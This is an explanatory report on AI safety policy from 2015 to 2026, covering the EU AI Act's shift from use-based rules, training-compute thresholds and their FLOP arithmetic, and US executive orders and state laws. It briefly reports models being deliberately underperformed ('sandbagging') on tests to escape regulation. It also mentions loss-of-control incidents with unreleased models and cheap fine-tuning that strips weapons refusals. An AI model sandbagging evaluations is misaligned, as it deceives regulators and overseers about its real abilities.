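# Past AI safety policy proposals: which went out of date, and why

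## What was proposed, and what it means for a proposal to go out of date

AI safety policy is the set of laws, government orders, international agreements and company promises meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Proposals go back to about 2015 and multiplied in 2023, the year after ChatGPT became popular. By December 2026 they ranged from a six-month halt in AI training to government inspectors inside AI companies.

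Nearly all of the proposals rest on assumptions about how a company builds an AI model, what makes one model more dangerous than another, and when somebody could still step in. Some of those assumptions have since stopped being true, so some proposals, including some that are now law, no longer serve their original purpose. Others still make technical sense but lost a vote.

### The main proposals, 2015 to 2026

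- January 2015, research. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced on 11 January, wanted more work on making AI safe and useful. They proposed no rules.
- May 2015, certification. Scherer (2015), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed indirect regulation through liability. An American agency would certify AI systems as safe, and companies could still sell uncertified ones but would face harsher liability for any harm.
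- March 2023, a pause. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 2023, licences. OpenAI argued for licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.
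- October 2023, a training-compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 singled out models by the amount of computation that went into training them. Most later state bills took their thresholds from it.
- May 2024, company promises. Leading AI companies, 20 of them by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to hold back a model whose risks they could not keep within limits.
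- June 2024, rules by use. The European Union enacted its AI Act. As Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, a 2025 essay, recounts, its drafters first aimed at AI systems in use and added duties for general-purpose models at the last minute.
- September 2024, a veto. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rejected S.B. 1047, a bill with heavy duties for developers of the largest models. A year later he signed a much lighter one, S.B. 53.
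- January 2025, a repeal. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recalls.
- September 2025, mandatory testing. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill, written with Senator Richard Blumenthal, that would set up an AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department, Roll Call (2026) reported.
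- April 2026, controlled access. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find software vulnerabilities by the thousand.
- June 2026, voluntary review. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Fortune (2026). Ten days later the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on a second Anthropic model, Fable. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing".
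- September 2026, binding standards or an accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent evaluations. Two weeks later the White House presented an order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.
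- December 2026, limits on pace. Three serious bills were before Congress, none of them law, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act would let the government cap how fast a company's models gain abilities.

A company proposed licensing in 2023. That proposal failed, but in 2026 a Democratic senator and an administration that had previously disavowed licensing both proposed it again.

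### How developers make and use a large model

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. The weights scale the signals that pass between the artificial neurons of a network, and together they determine how the model turns an input into an output.

Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, and usually the largest. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text produces a model that contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

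Post-training makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to success (reinforcement learning). A growing share of the improvement in AI comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the yearly report that an international group of scientists writes for governments.

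Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer takes some computation, and a developer can choose to use more of it to get better results, which is called inference scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning systems" that work through intermediate steps before they answer, with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

This computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the amount of computation, not its speed, but even specialists confuse the two. CSIS, for example, spells the term out as operations "per second", which is how engineers rate chips. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act begin at 10^25 FLOP of training, and most American bills have used 10^26. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,170 years to reach 10^26, and ten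 thousand such chips would need about 116 days. Running the finished model does not count toward these thresholds, however much computation each answer takes.

What happens to a model's weights after training matters as much for policy as how the developer made them. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a service, which it can monitor, change or switch off. With open weights, it publishes them, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Abilities can also spread by a middle route, distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first model's answers.

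### The four parts of a proposal

Any rule for AI has to settle four things. It needs a trigger, the test that decides which models or companies it covers. It needs a duty, the thing those companies must do. It needs a checkpoint, the moment at which the rule acts. And it needs some way of being updated, even if that is only the passing of a new law. Four proposals from the timeline come apart like this:

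| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Checkpoint | Way of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's certification agency | AI systems for commercial sale, as the agency defines AI | Get certified, or accept strict liability for harm | Before sale, then in court after harm | Agency revises the definition, legislature ratifies it |
| Pause letter | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Stop training for at least six months | During development | None stated |
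| EU AI Act, top tier for general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European AI Office | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure it | Before release and after incidents | Office can designate models below the line |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of cyber ability | Give the government early access (voluntary) | Up to a month before release | Agencies maintain the test |

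Every cell depends on an assumption about the technology. The assumption is easiest to see in triggers. Legislators want to catch dangerous models but cannot measure danger directly, so they pick something they can measure. A training-compute threshold works if dangerous abilities need a lot of training computation and rarely appear without it. CSIS considers two ways this assumption could fail. Models above 10^26 operations might run for months without a serious incident, which would mean the rule burdens harmless products. Or more efficient methods might put the same abilities into smaller models, and the rule would miss them. The June 2026 order relies instead on testing for an ability directly, through what JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes as a classified benchmarking process. This approach assumes that the test measures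 what a model can really do.

Any duty to test depends on the same assumption. Leicht doubts that current tests are reliable enough for this, because developers might train a model towards the test or have it underperform on purpose ("sandbagging") so that a rule doesn't apply to it.

A checkpoint is based on the assumption that the danger comes after the check and that the model changes little afterward. A check at public release comes before strangers can use the model, but it is too late if the model can do damage while only its makers are using it. The groups behind the September 2026 Senate letter pointed to loss-of-control incidents with models that no company had released, and asked for examination before internal use as well.

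A rule can be updated only if somebody notices the change in time and has the power to act. Scherer warned early on that agencies make rules slowly, and that a rule may take effect only after the product it targets has caused harm "or even become obsolete." How much this matters depends on how the law allows updates. The European AI Office can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own authority. An early draft of California's S.B. 53 gave the state's attorney general a weaker power, which the final text removed. He could report to the legislature that smaller developers had become dangerous, but the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover them.

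Noticing in time that a proposal is going out of date may be the harder part. Leicht points out that the same chips are used for training and inference, so an outsider watching data centres being built could not have predicted the shift to reasoning systems. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to observe, but they appear after the fact.

Some proposals assume much less than others about how AI is developed. Whistleblower protection works roughly the same whether a company gets its results from pretraining or from inference. Leicht counts reporting requirements and published safety plans in the same group and supports them, though he thinks they cannot settle the big questions by themselves. A rule that could settle those questions will need technical details, which can change.

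### Stale, defeated, repealed, revised

A proposal is stale when its mechanism no longer works because a technical assumption behind it has failed, whether or not anyone ever adopted the proposal. Calling a proposal stale therefore requires identifying what the mechanism was meant to do and which assumption it relied on, then showing that the assumption failed after the proposal appeared. If the assumption was false from the start, the proposal was mistaken rather than stale. A proposal can also be old without being stale. Scherer's scheme is eleven years old, but its central device, harsher liability for uncertified systems, never depended on how a company trains a model. Some proposals are only partly stale, as when a trigger no longer identifies the right models but the duty it triggers would still be worth imposing.

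Proposals have met four outcomes. New technology made some out of date, as general-purpose models did to the EU's original plan to regulate mainly AI systems in use. Politicians defeated others, including S.B. 1047. Some took effect and were later repealed, as Biden's order was by his successor. Others took effect and then changed, through amendments or the detailed guidance under them.

A government can defeat, repeal or revise a proposal whose mechanism has also been overtaken. S.B. 1047 is an example. Newsom's veto was a political act, but one of his reasons was technical: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. Leicht, writing after reasoning systems had appeared, thinks it would have been hard to classify the leading models of 2025 using the bill's thresholds. Biden's order is less informative. A new president with a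 different view of regulation revoked it, which isn't evidence about whether its compute threshold worked.

A law can go out of date without being defeated. In an invented example, a country requires any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to pass a test for biological-weapons knowledge before release. Three years later, a company trains a model with less than half that amount, lets it reason at length over each question, and gets the performance of models trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. The company releases it untested. Nobody has repealed the law, the inspectors are competent, and every company obeys, but the law does not cover a model that performs as well as those it requires to be tested.

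In the second country, parliament considers a bill that would require any AI company to report within three days if one of its models breaks into somebody else's computers. The bill fails by four votes, but it does not go out of date. It doesn't refer to training, so three years later it would work as well as on the day of the vote. A future parliament could pass it unchanged, whereas the first country has to find a new trigger.

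### How far to trust such judgements

The record is short, since the EU's AI Act dates from the middle of 2024 and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed to gain traction while more moderate ones became law, so most of the practical experience is with light rules, and we can largely only guess how a strict one would have aged. If S.B. 1047 had become law, regulators might have adjusted its thresholds, and companies might have redesigned their training runs to stay under them.

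Hindsight is also a problem, because a failed assumption is easy to identify afterwards. The fairest check is whether anybody objected at the time. Newsom's September 2024 warning about small models meets that test. Leicht's verdict on the same bill came the following summer, so it deserves a little less credit as a prediction, though it may still be right as a diagnosis.

The same event can also count for or against a rule depending on who describes it. The EU fills in the AI Act's broadly worded duties through a Code of Practice. Leicht treats the code as a repair made necessary by inference scaling and frequent, incremental model releases. CSIS describes it as a choice legislators made at the outset because they knew the technology was young. The code is evidence that the Act had become partly out of date if Leicht is right, or that its method of updating is working as intended if CSIS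 is.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a rule still picks out the right models if they don't know what triggers it. For example, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

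## Rules by use: the EU's first draft and general-purpose models

In the EU's first draft of its AI Act, the trigger for the rules was the finished system's intended use, regardless of how a company built its model. This trigger was public from the start. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the member governments negotiate, and the European Parliament then each amended it.

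### The draft of April 2021

The Commission based the draft on product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or medical device must show that the product is safe before selling it. The draft banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies could sell systems for high-risk uses if they met a set of requirements. For chatbots and some other systems, the only duty was to tell people they were dealing with a machine. The draft added no duties for most other software.

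An AI system could be high-risk either as a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection or by serving a purpose on a list that covered eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. Classification was "based on the intended purpose of the AI system", according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. The provider itself set that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

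Most of the duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever put the system on the market, even if somebody else had designed it. Before the sale, the provider had to identify risks, check that the training data suited the purpose, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and make sure a person could oversee it. For most listed uses, the provider then certified its own compliance, and only biometric identification could require an outside assessor. After the sale, the provider had to watch for problems and report serious incidents, and any substantial modification required a new assessment.

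These rules assume that someone can say, before the sale, what the system is for. Its purpose determines whether the law applies, which people the training data must represent, what the tests should measure, and when a change is big enough to require a new assessment. That was a fair assumption about a program that graded exams or scored loan applications, if one company had gathered the data, trained the program for that task and sold it.

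The European Commission described its draft as "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices", and the draft did plan for change. Under it, the Commission could add new high-risk uses to the list without a new law, but only within the eight areas, and it could not add a model with no particular use.

### A hiring tool built on a general model

The same general-purpose model can summarise contracts, write code and answer medical questions, and businesses build thousands of products on it that the developer may never hear about.

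Suppose a firm of thirty people sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm hasn't trained a model itself. It pays for access to a large developer's general-purpose model and sends it each CV with a page of instructions. Under the 2021 draft, the tool is high-risk because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses, and the firm is the tool's provider.

The firm's first difficulty is that the draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and the firm has never seen the data behind the model. It can still test the tool. If tests showed that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which hurts mothers in particular, the firm could rewrite its instructions to the model, hide the dates on each CV or switch to another supplier, but it couldn't retrain the model. The developer could, and one correction might help every customer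 with the same problem, yet the draft placed no comparable duty on the developer. An introductory paragraph said that suppliers of components such as "pre-trained models" should "cooperate, as appropriate", but in EU law such paragraphs explain the binding articles and create no duties.

Then the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The firm's paperwork now describes a model its product no longer uses, and the firm has to work out whether the replacement counts as a substantial modification, even though it did not make the change and may not be able to inspect it.

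The draft worked even less well when there was no firm between the model's developer and the employer. A personnel officer can paste forty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. The developer never offered the chatbot for recruitment, so its stated purpose isn't on the list. Providers did have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for systems that already counted as high-risk. Under the Act as it now stands, an organisation that repurposes somebody else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's obligations, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). This makes the employer responsible, although it is even less able than the thirty-person firm to change how the model behaves.

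### From exemption to a separate chapter

The member governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT was released. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text of 29 November, added an article on general-purpose systems. It said these systems had no "intended purpose" as the law used the term, so selling one triggered none of the requirements. That followed from the draft's logic, but it would have put all the duties on a firm that used such a system for hiring, and none on the developer.

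The Council reversed itself in December 2022. Under its new position, some of the high-risk requirements would have applied to general-purpose systems that others might build into high-risk products, but only after the Commission had specified how. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", regardless of what anyone later built with them. CSIS reports that government negotiators remained reluctant to burden the developers of the largest models.

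The final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of the largest models, mainly those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, also have the top-tier duties, from evaluation to security. Companies that fine-tune another developer's model have light transparency duties. European Parliament Research's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

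The new chapter left the older part of the law almost intact, including the tiers, the list of uses, the provider's responsibility and the self-assessment. It gives the hiring firm better information about the model it rents, but no clear right to have the career-break problem fixed. The code of practice that details the largest developers' duties includes threats to fundamental rights among the risks they should examine, but a developer could satisfy that with a general study of discrimination and never look at how one customer's tool ranks CVs.

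Supervision is also split, because a national authority oversees the thirty-person firm while the Commission's AI Office oversees the model it depends on. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally oversees both model and product when the same corporate group makes them. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, one authority could trace a fault in the ranking back to the model's weights.

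### Where the high-risk duties stand in late 2026

The high-risk duties, the centre of the 2021 draft, do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that postponed them.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
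| Original list of banned practices | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Ban on systems for non-consensual sexual imagery and child abuse material | Not in the 2024 Act | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

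The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that did not exist yet, not to general-purpose models. Standards matter because the law presumes that a provider that follows an official one complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and European Parliament Research records that the bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others are still in development, and the Commission has not requested any for general-purpose models.

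Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the new requirements even after the December 2027 deadline. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. That works for a machine with a fixed design, but for a hiring tool that runs on a rented model, somebody will have to decide whether a new version of the model counts as a change in the tool's design.

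Legislators also trimmed the duties by moving most of the rules for AI in machinery into machinery law, letting small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, and narrowing the definition of a safety component. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the EU mostly gained time.

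The narrower definition of a safety component again depends on the purpose "as determined by the provider", so five years after the first draft, legislators were still regulating by intended use. The new ban on sexual imagery, however, covers both systems that a provider intends for such material and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without reasonable safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban by stating a harmless purpose in the manual. This comes closer to solving the problem of regulating by purpose than anything in the high-risk rules, but it applies to only one narrow kind of harm.

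### Did regulation by use fail?

Regulating by use went out of date for harms that come from a model's abilities. No company lists help with a biological weapon among its product's intended purposes, so legislators could not have covered such harms by adding more uses to the high-risk list. They needed a chapter about models.

Regulating by use still makes sense for most of the harms the Commission had in mind in 2021. Whether a ranking of CVs discriminates depends on the job, who applies and what the employer does with the score. A developer testing its model for general use knows none of this. The same model may also write birthday poems, which don't need the scrutiny that hiring decisions do. The employer and the tool's seller know the setting, and a rejected applicant can find them.

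The draft's trigger held up for the uses it listed, but its allocation of duties did not. It gave nearly all the duties to the last company in the supply chain, on the assumption that this company controlled the product. General-purpose models made that assumption false for a growing share of products. Calling this part of the draft out of date is slightly generous, since it already mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models in April 2021 and gave them almost no duties.

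Legislators kept the approach in the 2026 amendments, but this adds little evidence that it works, because they faced an August deadline and could not realistically have rewritten the Act's whole basis. Enforcement would provide better evidence, but for the high-risk duties it will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Leicht's moving target

Leicht argues more broadly that the Act's drafters repeatedly "took aim at the technical paradigm of the day" and soon found that it had moved on. General-purpose models made the first draft outdated, and inference scaling and frequent small updates then did the same to the revised version. He wrote this in July 2025, just after the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws. He was glad the ban had failed, but he concluded that nobody yet knew enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively.

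The record supports him on the first miss, except that EU lawmakers did notice general-purpose models. The Council wrote about them seven months after the draft appeared, chose to exempt them, and changed its mind a year later. He calls the eventual repair "last-minute", which fits the compute threshold better than the duties on developers, an idea Parliament had adopted a year before the Act became law.

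The original draft made a business assumption, that the company selling a product also controls how it works. It wasn't really aimed at a technical paradigm either, since a CV-ranking tool is high-risk whether it runs on a simple statistical formula or on the newest reasoning model. The compute threshold is a much better example of what Leicht means, because it depends on how developers get their results.

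Leicht sees no easy solution. He finds transparency rules useful but too limited. Liability sounds general, he thinks, but becomes hard to apply when a system acts on its own and responsibility is unclear. Leicht also considers a law that takes effect only once AI reaches some measurable level, but thinks the condition would be either too vague for companies to plan around or open to the same gaming as any other test. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

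The EU has accidentally created something like that last problem. A hiring tool sold in December 2027 will be among the first to face duties that the Commission proposed more than six and a half years earlier. With a gap that long, even rules that were well designed when proposed can be out of date by the time they apply.

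## Training-compute thresholds: how they work and what they assumed

The AI Act's first draft had missed general-purpose models, so EU lawmakers needed a trigger for them that did not depend on a model's purpose. They chose the amount of computation used to train the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the same measure, and New York and Illinois have since put it into laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

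### Why computation

Regulators wanted to examine the riskiest models before their public release. Testing what each model can do is the obvious way to find them, but good tests are expensive and can't be run until the model exists. The number of operations used in training is easier to determine. A company planning a large training run reserves thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it can estimate the number beforehand. Afterwards it can calculate the figure from its records, and a cloud provider that rented out the chips can confirm it without seeing the training data or the model's design.

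Training compute is useful as a measure only if it is connected with ability, and scaling laws supplied that connection. Researchers had found that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls predictably as developers increase the model's size and training data, and therefore the compute used. Lower loss tends to go with better results on real tasks, though these improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions could barely do arithmetic, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP performance rose well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring each answer as either right or wrong. Even so, regulators had a reason to watch the largest models, because nobody could list their new abilities in advance.

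### Heim and Koessler's first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. They argue that it correlates with risk, is cheap to calculate and can be estimated before training, and that outsiders can check it. It also rises with a developer's spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. It is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A threshold based on test scores is easier to evade, since a developer can arrange a low score without making the model less capable.

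Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. It correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can cope if they do. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy" and design their proposal around that limitation.

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and look seriously for dangers. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can start at the threshold, provided the company may drop them if tests show they were unnecessary. EU law already uses a similar filter to select which online platforms must assess their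 risks, based on a count of 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler would not use compute thresholds for most AI rules, since discrimination in hiring or a breach of copyright can involve a model of any size.

They also went through the alternatives:

- Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but there is little historical data to base them on.
- Capability tests are closer to the danger, but companies can game them and can run them only once a model exists.
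- "Effective compute" adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. Nobody has agreed on how to measure it, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress.
- A model's number of users is unknown until after release.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, argues for thresholds on practical grounds. Without some filter, a government looking for dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which startups could not afford.

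The first-filter defence is good against the complaint that a large model may be harmless, because the second stage can clear it. It is much weaker against the opposite error, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches second-stage testing. Heim and Koessler accepted that this could happen and thought other rules would cover part of the gap.

They also expected that if the link between computation and risk weakened, it would do so gradually. They thought improvements after pretraining were "unlikely" to let a model match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more computation. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pretraining, and they advised regulators not to count it. An article in Transformer, published just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, was less confident. It suggested counting the computation used for reinforcement learning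 or even inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, which it admitted was "a bit of a fudge".

### Working out the number

The usual estimate for a large language model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of training tokens, which are fragments of text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

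Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

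6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is eighteen times the correct figure and well over the EU's threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the developer counts the operations the model actually performs.

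| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training computation | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^23, the EU's guide to what is a general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^25, the EU's top tier | Yes | No |
| Above 10^26, the line in Biden's order and in New York and Illinois | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and was trained with less than a tenth of the computation, yet it matched or beat Llama on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses a systemic risk, but does not presume this of DeepSeek-V3.

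Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours of chip time at half of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a company could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25. The margin hardly matters for Llama, but it could determine whether a model close to the threshold counts as over it.

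### What counts towards the total

The Act counts computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training text that another model writes), although Heim and Koessler advised counting pretraining alone. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments that added only to the engineers' knowledge. When a developer distils a larger "parent" model into a smaller one, the Commission also leaves out the computation that went into the parent.

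The guidelines treat everything the original developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model. A company whose model starts below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore has to keep tracking its total compute as it continues training, and must notify the Commission when it learns that the total will pass the threshold.

A company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level. It reasons that a big change takes a lot of computation. That is often true, but a short fine-tuning run could remove a model's refusals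 to help with weapons with far less than that.

New York and Illinois also count later training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly identical words, and both follow California's wording. New York's original definition was broader because it had a separate clause for models distilled from a frontier model, which the legislature removed, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The legislature also dropped a requirement that the original model's training cost more than $100 million.

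### The lines and the duties

| Rule | Line | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security of the weights and results of safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
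| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit of the larger companies from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |

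Biden's order imposed the lightest requirements. Companies had to report on any safety tests they ran but did not have to run them, though Heim and Koessler expected that few would want to tell the government they had run none. By July 2024, nine months after the order was issued, no developer had reported a model above its general threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Because the order also covered training in progress, it might have applied to Grok-3 before release, but it did not last long enough to show how well the general threshold selected models.

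The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and attached heavier duties, but a model above the threshold is only presumed to fall under them. Under the guidelines, a provider can use benchmark results and design details to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It must comply with the duties while the Commission decides. Its safeguards don't count in its favor, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

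New York and Illinois add a second trigger, revenue. A small company with a model above 10^26 operations has to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to produce a safety framework and risk assessments. New York originally used computation to identify large developers too, and switched to revenue when it amended the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both laws treat computation as a first filter in one respect, since passing 10^26 does not by itself bar a release. But the company sets its own capability thresholds for the second stage, and Illinois's auditors will check whether it has complied with the law, a narrower question than whether its model is dangerous.

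### How many models are above the lines

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name four models above 10^25, though only one was identified from its developer's own figures, and they thought there might be a handful more. The European Commission similarly wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, and that reaching 10^25 cost tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI later counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were about to pass it.

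Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first date is less than a month away, but checking the forecast would require a count using the same criteria. The projection covers only notable models, and the true total is likely to be higher once 10^26 falls well behind the largest training runs, because a smaller share of the models above it will be notable or publicly documented. The trend is much clearer for 10^25, where the count of 33 models is about eight times the number that Heim and Koessler could name.

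All these counts are less certain than they look. When a developer publishes no details of a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for a rough census, but they can't serve as evidence that computation predicts performance, because they were derived from performance. Regulators can demand the developer's own estimate, but outsiders usually can't check how well a threshold is working.

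### How a fixed line ages

A fixed compute threshold starts to cover too many models once large training runs become common. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grew about fourfold a year, or tenfold in twenty months. Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth. The compute a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that rate a 10^26 run would take seven years to become as cheap as a 10^25 run had been. The rest of the growth came mostly from companies spending more. Cheaper chips matter more for which companies cross the threshold next, because they allow smaller firms, with less money for lawyers and tests, to reach it.

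France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's training-compute threshold to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations.

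Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The law journal article cites research suggesting that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, the computation needed falls tenfold in thirty months, so a developer in April 2026 could have used 10^25 FLOP to match a model that needed 10^26 when Biden signed his order. Neither New York's definition nor Illinois's would cover the newer model. Reasoning at the time of use and better post-training further reduce the training computation needed to reach a given ability.

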